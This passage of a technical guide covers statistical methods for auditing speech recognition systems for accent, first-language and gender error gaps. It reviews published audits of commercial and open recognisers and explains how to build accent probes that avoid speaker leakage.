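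The gap between the best and worst groups grows with the number of groups, even if the recogniser is perfectly fair. Suppose an auditor has 20 first-language groups of five people each, which is roughly what ALLSSTAR offers, and individual error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. By chance alone, the best and worst groups would typically be about 25 points apart.

Some researchers combine accuracy and fairness into one score. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) scores the group with the lowest error rate 100 and the group with the highest 0, with the others in between, and takes a weighted average. With two groups, the scores are 100 and 0 whether the gap is 20 percentage points or 0.2, so only a later adjustment for statistical significance can distinguish the two cases. The final score is 10 × log10(fairness score / WER), so a system that halves both its error rate and its fairness score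 keeps the same final score. This may be useful for ranking systems, but an auditor who publishes only the combined number hides the size of the gap between groups, which is what readers most need to know.

An audit should report every group's error rate. I'd emphasize the worst group's rate and the absolute gap, because both can be read directly as wrong words per hundred.

The ratio of the groups' error rates is more useful for comparing results across languages or recording conditions that differ in difficulty. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) also describes relative gaps as suited to comparing languages. Kolluri and colleagues chose their measures before the analysis, which stops an auditor from picking whichever measure makes the result look best.

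### How many speakers an audit needs

Because people within a group vary, two groups will have different averages even if the recogniser treats them alike. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that each group needs:

n > 2 (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the auditor wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The value z_α depends on how much risk of a false alarm the auditor accepts, and z_β on how much risk of missing a real gap. The formula works because the average error rate of n speakers has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and the gap has to be z_α + z_β times this second standard error.

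Herron and colleagues assume a gap of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.15, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (z_β = 0.84). They specify a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one direction and has a z_α of 1.645. These values give 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.0225 / 0.01, or about 28 speakers per group. They report about 35 because they used 1.96, the value for a two-sided test. A two-sided test is better for most audits, since the published gender gaps go in both directions.

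| Gap to detect | Standard deviation between speakers | Speakers per group, one-sided | Speakers per group, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15 points | 28 | 36 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 112 | 142 |
| 3 points | 15 points | 310 | 393 |
| 3 points | 5 points | 35 | 44 |

Detecting a three-point gap instead of a ten-point one takes about 11 times as many people, or nearly 400 per group, which is more than most collections of accented speech can provide. But speakers usually vary less when error rates are low, so the last row is more realistic for a recogniser with error rates of 3% and 6%. An auditor can estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot before deciding how many people to recruit.

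More recordings from the same people don't help much in measuring the gap, because they make each person's error rate more precise but don't change how much people differ. With ten speakers per group and a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers, the gap has a standard error of 6.7 points however much each person records. If one group has 20 people and the standard deviation is the same, the auditor can't reliably detect a gap under about nine points, even when comparing them with thousands of native speakers.

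*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial recognisers on 16 people from Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups. It reports average error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, and highly significant differences between groups (p < 0.001). By the formula, with four people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points. For a five-point gap between two groups of four to be that significant, the people within each group would need almost identical error rates, with a standard deviation of one or two points. The gap may well be real, since much larger studies have found one, but these 16 people are weak evidence for its size.

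### Bootstrap intervals

A confidence interval shows how far a measured gap might be from the true one. Auditors usually calculate it with the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. They do this at least 1,000 times, then discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

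The width of the interval depends on whether the auditor draws recordings or speakers. In the earlier example of three speakers, suppose that all of a person's recordings have the same error rate. Drawing recordings gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.28, which looks precise. Drawing speakers, with all their recordings, gives 0.10 to 0.30, which much better reflects the uncertainty of an estimate from three people.

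Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated 3,000 recordings and two recognisers whose error rates differed by half a percentage point. When recordings came in blocks of 30 with strongly correlated errors, 95% intervals from the ordinary method, which draws single recordings, contained the true difference only 41% of the time instead of 95%. Drawing whole blocks raised this to 96%. On real meetings and conversations, intervals from drawing blocks were 1.5 to 2 times as wide as those from drawing single recordings.

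To find the confidence interval for an error gap, an auditor would repeatedly resample speakers within each group, average by speaker, and subtract one group's average from the other's. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) resamples whole speakers 1,000 times. Kolluri and colleagues instead resampled individual recordings. They found that removing two layers raised the error rate for Black speakers by 0.9 points (p = 0.009), but the 7,799 recordings came from about 180 people, so the p-value is probably too low.

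The Fair-Speech release seems to lack speaker identifiers, which makes it hard to resample by speaker when bootstrapping the error gap. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) instead estimates from the data which recordings belong together and resamples them as blocks.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few speakers, because no resampling method can supply the variation among people who were never recorded. With four speakers, it can draw only 35 different samples, and its intervals tend to be too narrow. *Neyshekar* (2026), which describes a Persian speech collection, warns that even intervals based on its 30 test speakers rest on few clusters.

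### Separating speaker, text and group

The bootstrap doesn't correct for differences between the groups besides accent, such as gender or what people said. One solution is matching, as Koenecke and colleagues did, but this discards everyone without a match. A regression can use all the speakers and estimate several effects at once.

Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, introduced a version for speech recognition. For each recording, their model estimates the expected number of errors:

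log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + other effects

The first term accounts for longer recordings having more errors. The auditor wants to know the group effect, and the difference between two groups' effects gives the ratio of their error rates. The speaker effect allows some people to be harder to transcribe than others in their group. The regression treats the speakers as a random sample from a larger population and estimates how much speakers in that population vary, so statisticians call the speaker effect a random effect. A model with both random effects and ordinary (fixed) ones is a mixed-effects model. The other effects can include gender, age or the content of the sentence.

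The team tested this on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate of 5%. Each group had 5,000 recordings by 100 speakers, and error rates varied by speaker, typically from about 3.4% to 7.5%. An ordinary bootstrap on recordings gave a significant gap 42.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the mixed-effects model, which is close to the intended false-positive rate of 5%.

The two methods also differ on real data. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, the ordinary method showed significantly fewer errors for men than for women, with a ratio of 0.86. On the harder test set, it showed significantly more, with a ratio of 1.34. The sets have only 40 and 33 speakers. The mixed-effects model gave similar ratios (0.88 and 1.28), but its intervals were wide enough to include no gap.

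*Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) updates the method for language models that take audio input. It models insertions separately from deletions and substitutions. Liu uses a Poisson distribution for insertions because a recogniser can insert any number of words, and a binomial distribution, which has a maximum, for deletions and substitutions because they can't outnumber the words spoken. To account for what people said, Liu feeds the reference text to the model under test, reduces the model's internal activations to eight values per sentence, and adds these to the regression.

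On the clean LibriSpeech test set, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 3.2% for men and 4.5% for women, a ratio of 0.72. Adjusting for differences between speakers raised the ratio to 0.78, and adjusting for the text as well raised it to 0.82, which was no longer significantly different from 1. Liu concludes that differences between speakers and sentences largely explain the apparent gap. That conclusion is too strong for a test set of 40 speakers. The interval for the final ratio runs from 0.63 to 1.07, so men might make anywhere from 37% fewer errors than women to 7% more.

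Controlling for the text removes errors caused by a dialect's words or grammar from the group effect, which is also a drawback of having everyone read the same passage. It makes sense to run the regression both with and without this control. The regression with the control estimates the gap between people who say the same things, and the one without it estimates the gap they would face in practice.

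Repetition loops are a problem for both versions. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so if recordings average half an inserted word each, a recording with 100 inserted words should almost never occur, but it does when a decoder gets stuck in a loop. A speaker effect can't account for the extra words if the loop occurs in only one of the speaker's recordings. An auditor could count the recordings with loops in each group and report them separately.

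### Which words were lost

WER weights all errors equally, so an audit also needs to check which words the recogniser gets wrong for each group. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, examined a recogniser's errors on speech from 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, often of verbs and names, and most of the wrong words sounded similar to the right ones. A reader may not notice these mistakes, because the sentence can still make sense.

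*PAREDA* (2026) covers discussions of language technology by people with various accents. The smallest Whisper model had an average error rate of 45.8% on 54 technical terms and 7.6% on common grammatical words. The 45.8% figure presumably averages each term's own error rate, because the model got technical terms wrong 35 times out of 117, which is 30%. Either way, someone reading the transcript would lose much of the content, even though the overall error rate would look far better.

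Conversely, WER can exaggerate errors that do little harm. Scott and colleagues also compared the transcripts sound by sound with what people said, so that "into da" for "in today" counts as nearly right instead of as two wrong words. Error rates measured this way were 42% to 54% lower, partly because sounds are smaller units than words. The comparison still helps an auditor separate near misses from complete failures.

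Fluent errors may be the worst for the speaker, because they make it look as if the speaker said something else. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* gives an example in which Whisper large-v3 transcribed an Indian-accented speaker's "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A repetition loop can add far more to the error rate, but anyone can see that it's a mistake.

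Kadoma and colleagues suggest that the faulty subtitles in their experiment lowered viewers' opinion of the speakers by making the talks harder to follow. WER can't measure that effect. An auditor can come closer to measuring it by listing the words that matter most for the intended use, such as drug names and "not" in a clinic or employers' names in an interview, and calculating each group's error rate on those words alone, averaged by speaker as before.

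## What audits of accent and first-language gaps have found

### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in an audit that many later ones build on. They cut clips of 5 to 50 seconds from recorded interviews, choosing passages in which only the interviewee was talking. They matched the Black and white speakers' clips by age, gender and length, which left 2,141 clips from each group. Together these contained 19.8 hours of speech by 73 Black and 42 white speakers.

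All five systems made more errors on the Black speakers' clips than on the white speakers' clips. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. The averages across systems were 35% and 19%. If an error rate above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' clips had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

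The interviewees chose their own words, so the gap could have come from what they said rather than how they sounded. The team first checked whether Black speakers used words missing from the systems' vocabularies, which it estimated by collecting every word in each system's transcripts. Google's vocabulary covered 98.7% of the words that Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words that white speakers said, and the other systems were similar.

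They then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a language model rates as plausible at each point in a sentence. The companies' own language models were secret, so the team used three public ones. With all three, the Black speakers' clips were easier to predict than the white speakers' clips (a perplexity of 45 against 55 for GPT-2). Dialect grammar did make phrases harder to predict. For example, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But a linguist who coded 150 of the Black speakers' clips found an average of 3.5 dialect pronunciation features per clip and only 0.5 dialect grammar features.

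Koenecke and colleagues found 206 cases in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a". Averaged across the five systems they tested, the error rate was 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. They concluded that the gap came mainly from the systems' acoustic models, the components trained on audio, probably because too little of that audio came from Black speakers.

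The identical phrases are good evidence that pronunciation, rhythm and intonation can double the error rate on their own. They are weaker evidence that grammar adds nothing, because phrases that both groups said word for word leave out most constructions that only one group uses. The gap on these phrases was also smaller, at 10 points compared with 16 overall, though short, common phrases are probably easier for everyone.

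The published standard errors are about half a percentage point because they are based on the number of clips. Using the number of speakers instead, with the 15-point standard deviation from earlier, gives a standard error of about three points for the gap, and a 16-point gap is still far too large to be chance. The Princeville interviews, which had the highest error rates, were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, so recording quality may explain part of the difference between towns.

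According to Kolluri and colleagues, *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR* (Calbert Graham and Nathan Roll, 2024) found that Whisper was more accurate on North American accents than on British or Australian ones, and on native speakers than on non-native ones. Whisper's error rate also varied with the speaker's sex, type of first language and English proficiency.

### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

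Metzger and colleagues tested whether larger models trained on more data close these gaps, as developers often assume, by running 16 systems on eight datasets. The systems range from Mozilla's DeepSpeech, released in 2021, to Meta's Omnilingual, released in November 2025, and include three versions of Whisper. The datasets come from the Speech Accent Archive, L2-ARCTIC, ALLSSTAR and a collection of British and Irish accents. For each dataset, the team subtracted the error rate for mainstream American English, or for southern English in the British and Irish set, from the highest average error rate of any accent.

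The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented readings from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets, the British and Irish accents and the read part of L2-ARCTIC. In L2-ARCTIC, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. In the British and Irish set, the gap grew again with the latest releases, and Omnilingual's gap of 9.2 points matched the average for the whole period.

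Later systems were sometimes much worse than earlier ones. Meta's MMS, which came after Whisper large-v2 and covers more than 1,000 languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than Whisper large-v2 on one set of short sentences read by people whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda. NVIDIA's Canary did well on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but it transcribed an Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", which Whisper large-v2 had transcribed correctly.

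Metzger and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers use. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations they counted in the technical reports for these systems considered a range of accents. Developers will see before release if a new model gets worse at mainstream American English, but they can miss a drop for Nkore speakers.

The team also averaged the increase in error rate across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. The table gives these averages in percentage points.

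| Dataset | Accent with most errors | Setback for that accent | Setback for the standard accent | Standard accent's rank (1 = smallest setback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 | 1 of 7 |
| L2-ARCTIC, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 | 2 of 7 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 | 3 of 12 |
| British and Irish accents | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 | 5 of 6 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2 of 22 |
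| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2 of 21 |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 | 2 of 22 |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 | 2 of 22 |

Choosing the worst accent in each dataset exaggerates the gaps. If a model served 21 accents equally well, with groups as small as ALLSSTAR's and the same 15-point standard deviation, chance alone would typically put the worst accent 12 or 13 points above its true average. Chance could therefore explain a good part of a 26-point gap, but not all of it.

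Larger increases in error rate are also partly due to higher starting error rates. A system that doubles every accent's error rate adds 5 percentage points for an accent that started at 5% and 15 points for one that started at 15%.

The ranks in the last column are more convincing because they don't depend on which minority accent the team chose. Mainstream American English had one of the three smallest setbacks in all seven datasets that include it. The British and Irish set is an exception, because four other accents had smaller setbacks than southern English.

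The lack of narrowing in the other six datasets is weak evidence that nothing improved. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap is statistically significant only if it is stronger than about −0.5, so the test would miss moderate progress. The systems also had different purposes. Someone who needed an English transcript in 2023 could have kept using Whisper, so the 65-point setback didn't necessarily affect anyone. I think the study is strong evidence that progress for minority accents is unreliable, and weaker evidence about how much the best available system has improved.

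### Audits of newer systems

Metzger and colleagues tested no systems released in 2026. In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems, some of them newer than those Metzger and colleagues tested, on about ten hours of YouTube speech in each of six English accents. The table gives word error rates, in percent, for six of the 15 systems.

| System | Indian | Filipino | Singaporean | Chinese | Japanese | Scottish |
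|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.0 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 7.2 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 24.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 17.6 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 8.3 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 34.4 |
| Azure | 33.0 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 17.1 | 38.0 | 35.9 | 66.1 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

Scottish English had the highest error rate for 12 of the 15 systems, and Indian English had the lowest for 14. Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, had fewer errors than the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash on all six accents, and its error rate on Scottish English was only three points higher than that of the best Qwen models. A newer system is therefore not necessarily a better choice for speakers with these accents.

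The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from accent. Tu and colleagues found channels through clues such as titles, descriptions and comments, so the Scottish videos may have had worse microphones, more background noise or harder topics than the Indian ones. The benchmark also has no mainstream American or southern British recordings for comparison.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of voice assistants for finance, found smaller differences between British accents. Cohere's recogniser had a gap in error rate of 1.6 percentage points between the best and worst of four accent groups. NVIDIA's Nemotron had the same error rate, 17.4%, for Scottish and southern English speakers. But Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a gap of 9.4 points when it received the audio in chunks, because its error rate for Scottish speakers rose to 22.2%. The four groups are broad, and one contains everyone without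 a British accent, so there may be larger gaps within them.

On read speech, the best newer systems have much smaller gaps in absolute terms. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports error rates for six accent groups in Common Voice. Whisper small's error rate was 6.3% for Canadians and 20.3% for speakers with African accents, a gap of 14 points. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's ranged from 4.4% for Australians to 8.0% for speakers with African accents, a gap of 3.6 points. However, Common Voice is often used as training data, so a small gap there may not carry over to other recordings. Larger models also don't always do better. The larger of two versions of IBM's Granite had an error rate of 16.1% for African accents, compared with 10.0% for the smaller one.

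The size of the gap in those results varied, but for each of six models, African and Indian accents had the two highest error rates, and Canadians and Australians had lower error rates than Americans. Kolluri and colleagues, who also used Common Voice, found that a system built on Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 11.1% for American accents and 15.8% for Indian and South Asian ones. Removing eight encoder layers raised these rates to 17.8% and 24.8%. As on Fair-Speech, this widened the gap in percentage points but barely changed the ratio.

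Conversational speech is harder for speech recognition models. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) describes 129 hours of role-played calls between agents and customers in 14 English accents. Its makers recorded the calls themselves, so recent open models are unlikely to have trained on them. Even models with good average accuracy had large gaps between their best and worst accents.

Some newer systems answer questions directly from speech, so an audit can measure how often they answer correctly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) did this with synthetic voices. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of questions asked in a General American accent and 88.1% of those asked in a Mandarin accent. It was wrong 1.9 times as often for the Mandarin accent, about the same as the ratio of word error rates that Koenecke and colleagues found between Black and white speakers.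 The questions were the same in every voice, so wording can't explain the gap, but the synthetic accents may differ from real ones.

*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports an error rate of about 38% for the best large models on Nepali-accented English, compared with 2% to 3% on clean audiobook readings. The audiobook figure comes from the models' documentation and a different kind of recording, and the paper warns against attributing the whole difference to accent. Measuring the accent gap fairly would require native speakers recorded in the same way.

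### Why studies disagree about gender

*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that most studies of gender found more errors for women, some found no difference and others found more errors for men. The direction of the gap can change with the recogniser, the recordings and the speakers.

*Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) found that Whisper small made more errors for women. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) found slightly more errors for men, measured by match error rate, a variant of WER that can't exceed 100%. The table lists these results alongside those from audits described earlier.

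| Audit | System and speech | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Five commercial systems, interviews with white Americans | 21% | 17% |
| Koenecke and colleagues | The same systems, interviews with Black Americans | 41% | 30% |
| Veliche and colleagues | Whisper large-v2, voice commands | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* | Several systems, read speech | 6.9% | 5.3% |
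| *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* | Whisper small | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Liu | Qwen2-Audio, audiobook readings | 3.2% | 4.5% |

Some of these gaps partly reflect other differences between the men and women. The Fair-Speech gap disappeared when Herron and colleagues compared people who were otherwise alike, and the gap Liu found was no longer significant after adjustment. In the interviews, the Black men used about a third more dialect features per word than the Black women. Koenecke and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that men speak more informally in conversation, shortening and reducing their pronunciations more and hesitating more often.

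The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of women's speech in the training data explains the opposite gap. *Exploring Gender Disparities* also reports an experiment with models trained on different proportions of women's speech. Training on men only gave almost no gap (8.48% for women and 8.42% for men). The gap was 1.47 points with 10% women, 0.09 with 60%, and 1.89 with 100%. If the proportion of women were the main cause, the gap should change steadily, so these jumps are probably due in large part to chance differences between training runs.

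In its literature review, *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) mistakenly cites the Whisper small study as evidence of more errors on men's speech, but the study's own figures show more on women's. According to the same review, Graham and Roll found gender gaps that reversed from one model to another.

Men have higher error rates than women most consistently among African American speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found more errors for men in every system and every analysis, though the difference was significant in only some of them. Because it uses the same interview collection as Koenecke and colleagues, its agreement with their study shows that the pattern persists in newer systems, but not that it holds for other African American speakers.

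Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two recognisers that output speech sounds instead of words. Error rates for men and women were similar in three of four speech collections, including one of interviews with African Americans. In the fourth, one recogniser did significantly worse on women, while the other did worse on men, though that difference was not significant.

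An auditor shouldn't assume which gender a new system will serve worse. It is more useful to report results for men and women separately within each accent group, as Koenecke and colleagues did. Otherwise, a single average would combine a gender gap of four points among white speakers with one of eleven points among Black speakers.

### Why studies disagree about native speakers

Most audits find more errors for non-native speakers, sometimes many more. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* reports a match error rate for read speech of 0.7% for Americans and 14.3% for native Vietnamese speakers. Native Hindi speakers had the fewest errors of any non-native group. Metzger and colleagues also found the most errors for Vietnamese speakers, but both results come from the L2-ARCTIC collection, which has only four Vietnamese speakers.

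Other audits find little difference, or more errors for native speakers. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) compared monolingual and multilingual English speakers in the United Kingdom on three recognisers and found no significant difference overall (p = 0.13). Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 did worse on Somali speakers, but NeMo was consistent across language groups. In Fair-Speech, recognisers make slightly more errors on native speakers, a gap that Herron and colleagues traced to the Black native speakers.

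These results are less contradictory than they look, because native and non-native speakers both vary so much that a study's result depends heavily on which speakers it includes from each group. Models will probably recognize native speakers much better in a study that compares Americans reading aloud with Vietnamese students reading aloud, but may recognize them much worse in one that compares Scottish YouTubers with Indian ones.

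*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) groups English speakers by whether they are native speakers, whether their speech is standard American, and whether English is their native, second or foreign language. An auditor can compare the three groupings to see whether a gap follows native status or closeness to standard American speech.

Audits have found higher error rates for Black Americans more consistently than they have found an effect of native-speaker status. The racial gap appeared in all five commercial systems in a 2020 audit. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* found that all nine recognisers it tested on Fair-Speech had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. The size of the gap between Black and white speakers varied greatly. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B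 had lower error rates for both groups but a much wider gap, at 8.5% and 2.8%.

First-language rankings are less reliable. Indian accents were among the worst recognised in Common Voice and the best in *GigaSpeechBench*, and Hindi speakers were the best recognised non-native group in L2-ARCTIC. Common Voice contributors labelled "Indian" may have first languages other than Hindi, and the YouTubers in *GigaSpeechBench* chose to speak English in public. An auditor should look for the same result in at least two collections with different speakers before deciding that a recogniser is good or bad at an accent.

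### What errors cost speakers

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) examines what people do when a speech recogniser gets them wrong, which word error rate doesn't measure. Liang and Wassink surveyed or interviewed 215 people in Atlanta, Miami Beach and Tucson and on the Gulf Coast between 2023 and 2025. Most were African American, Creole, Caribbean or Native American, and all described themselves as speakers of an underrepresented dialect.

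When a system failed, 83% of participants said they repeated themselves. The questionnaire used outside Atlanta offered more detailed options, and 73% of participants there said they spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. About half of all participants, and 80% in Tucson, said they stopped using the technology. Many probably meant that they gave up on that attempt, not on speech recognition, since participants also reported using voice technology regularly.

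Just over half of participants reported feeling excluded because of their culture, ethnicity or race. Some blamed themselves even though they knew the fault was in the software. A participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Still, 76% were willing to provide voice samples to improve the systems.

The survey had no comparison group of mainstream American speakers, who also repeat themselves to voice assistants, so it can't show how much of this effort is due to dialect. It also didn't measure speech recognition error rates for the participants. The team recruited through community centres, universities, advertisements and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with bad experiences to describe. The study is better evidence of the kinds of harm that errors cause than of how common each one is.

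The survey also suggests that auditing a recogniser on recordings from its own users would understate the error gap. People who have learned to speak slowly or imitate a white American accent will get fewer errors than they would in their ordinary speech, and people who have given up using the recogniser won't appear in the recordings. An audit that relies on a company's usage data should therefore also include recordings of people talking to each other.

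## Building a probe for accent, first language or gender

After an audit finds an error gap between groups, the auditor can train a probe to test whether the trait that separates them can be predicted from the recogniser's representations. A probe is easy to program, but it can score almost perfectly without having learned anything about accent.

### From recordings to a classifier

The auditor freezes the model's weights and runs every recording through the model. Roll and colleagues save the output of each layer and also the input to the first layer, which they count as layer 0, so an encoder with L layers gives L + 1 sets of representations.

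The recordings in L2-ARCTIC last 3.6 seconds on average. For a recording of that length, the largest Whisper encoder outputs about 180 positions of 1,280 numbers at each of 33 depths, or 7.6 million numbers in total. Researchers often reduce this amount by averaging over the positions, which leaves one list of 1,280 numbers per recording at each depth. Herron and colleagues explain that averaging should cancel out the individual speech sounds and leave whatever stays the same throughout the recording, such as the speaker's voice.

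Roll and colleagues instead keep the positions separate and give each one its recording's label. When testing, they average the accuracy within each recording so that long recordings count no more than short ones. This method supplies far more training examples, but 180 positions from one sentence provide much less evidence about an accent than 180 independent examples would.

The auditor then trains a separate classifier for each layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe as:

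p = softmax(A h + b)

Here h is the representation, A is a grid of weights with one row per class, and b is a list with one number per class. For each class, the probe multiplies every number in h by its weight, adds up the results, and adds the class's number from b. This gives each class a score, s, and the softmax turns the scores of the K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K))

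If Hindi scores 2 and the other five first languages score 0, the probability of Hindi is 7.39 / (7.39 + 5), or 0.60. Training adjusts A and b to raise the probability of the correct label. A six-language probe on a Whisper layer has 7,686 numbers to adjust, compared with hundreds of millions in the encoder.

Putting all the inputs on the same scale first helps. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, standardise each input using its mean and standard deviation across the training recordings only. Including the test recordings would give the probe a little information about them in advance.

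### Scoring the probe

If every class has the same number of recordings, accuracy is a good enough measure. With six first languages in equal numbers, guessing gives 1/6, or 16.7%. Most collections are less balanced. If 90 of 100 test recordings come from native speakers, a probe that always answers "native" has an accuracy of 90%. Macro-F1 corrects for this. It starts with a score for each class:

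F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of recordings from the class that the probe labels correctly, FN is the number it puts in another class, and FP is the number from other classes that it puts in this one. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so a class of 10 recordings counts as much as a class of 90. The probe that always answers "native" gets an F1 of 0.95 for native speakers and 0 for non-native speakers, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

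The macro-F1 expected by chance depends slightly on class sizes. Bourrel and colleagues calculated it as 0.190, not 0.200, for five accent groups of 128 to 404 recordings each.

To compare encoders with different numbers of layers, Roll and colleagues use peak depth:

peak depth = (layer with the highest probe score) / L

For example, Whisper medium has 24 layers, and Bourrel and colleagues got their best accent score from it at layer 17, a peak depth of 0.71.

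Peak depth can be misleading when scores barely change from layer to layer, because a half-point difference might move it from 0.3 to 0.7. Roll and colleagues also measure peak width, the share of layers that score at least 70% of the best score. This works for a trait with many classes, but for a two-class trait with a best score of 0.70, the threshold would be 0.49, which is below chance, so nearly every layer would count. Plotting the whole curve with the chance level marked avoids the problem.

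Roll and colleagues average peak depths over several speech collections. If a trait peaks at 0.2 in one collection and 0.8 in another, the average is 0.5, a depth where it may not peak in either. They also use test scores to find the peak. Picking the best of 33 layers and reporting its score on the same speakers will overstate the score, so it's better to choose the layer with one set of speakers and measure its score with another.

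### Why a random split fails on L2-ARCTIC

L2-ARCTIC looks well suited to a first-language probe. Texas A&M University's documentation lists 26,867 recordings, split about evenly among speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. Most of the speakers read the same set of sentences, so a probe could learn almost nothing about first language from the words.

The L2-ARCTIC corpus has only 24 speakers, four for each first language. *L2-ARCTIC* (Zhao, Sonsaat and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier release with just one man and one woman for each of five languages, so an auditor should count the speakers in their copy.

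If the auditor puts a random 80% of the recordings in the training set and the rest in the test set, each person contributes about 900 recordings to training and 220 to testing. The probe can then get a perfect score by learning which label goes with each of the 24 voices, such as "Hindi" for one and "Korean" for another, even if the speakers have no accents.

He and Beigi (2026), in *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT*, measured how accuracy changes when the test speakers are absent from the training data. They trained DistilHuBERT, a compact self-supervised model, together with the classifier, rather than training a probe on a frozen model. When the same speakers appeared in both the training and test data, accuracy on the six languages was 99.76% for a publicly available version and 100% for their own. They then held out one speaker of each language for testing, and repeated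 this four times so that every speaker was tested. Average accuracy was 81.4%. The public version's accuracy on recordings from other collections was 44.5%.

Some of the drop from 100% to 81.4% may have come from training on 18 voices instead of 24. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) kept the amount of data the same in both conditions for a different task, detecting depression from speech, and accuracy still fell substantially on new speakers. With one set of features that barely identified the speaker, accuracy stayed between 62% and 67%. It was much higher only when the features preserved identity.

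*Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (2026), which adapts recognisers to accents, rotates speakers in the same way but also tests only on sentences that are not in the training data. This test is stricter because a probe could otherwise learn how a particular sentence sounds in each accent. This restriction leaves only 41 minutes of test speech in each round.

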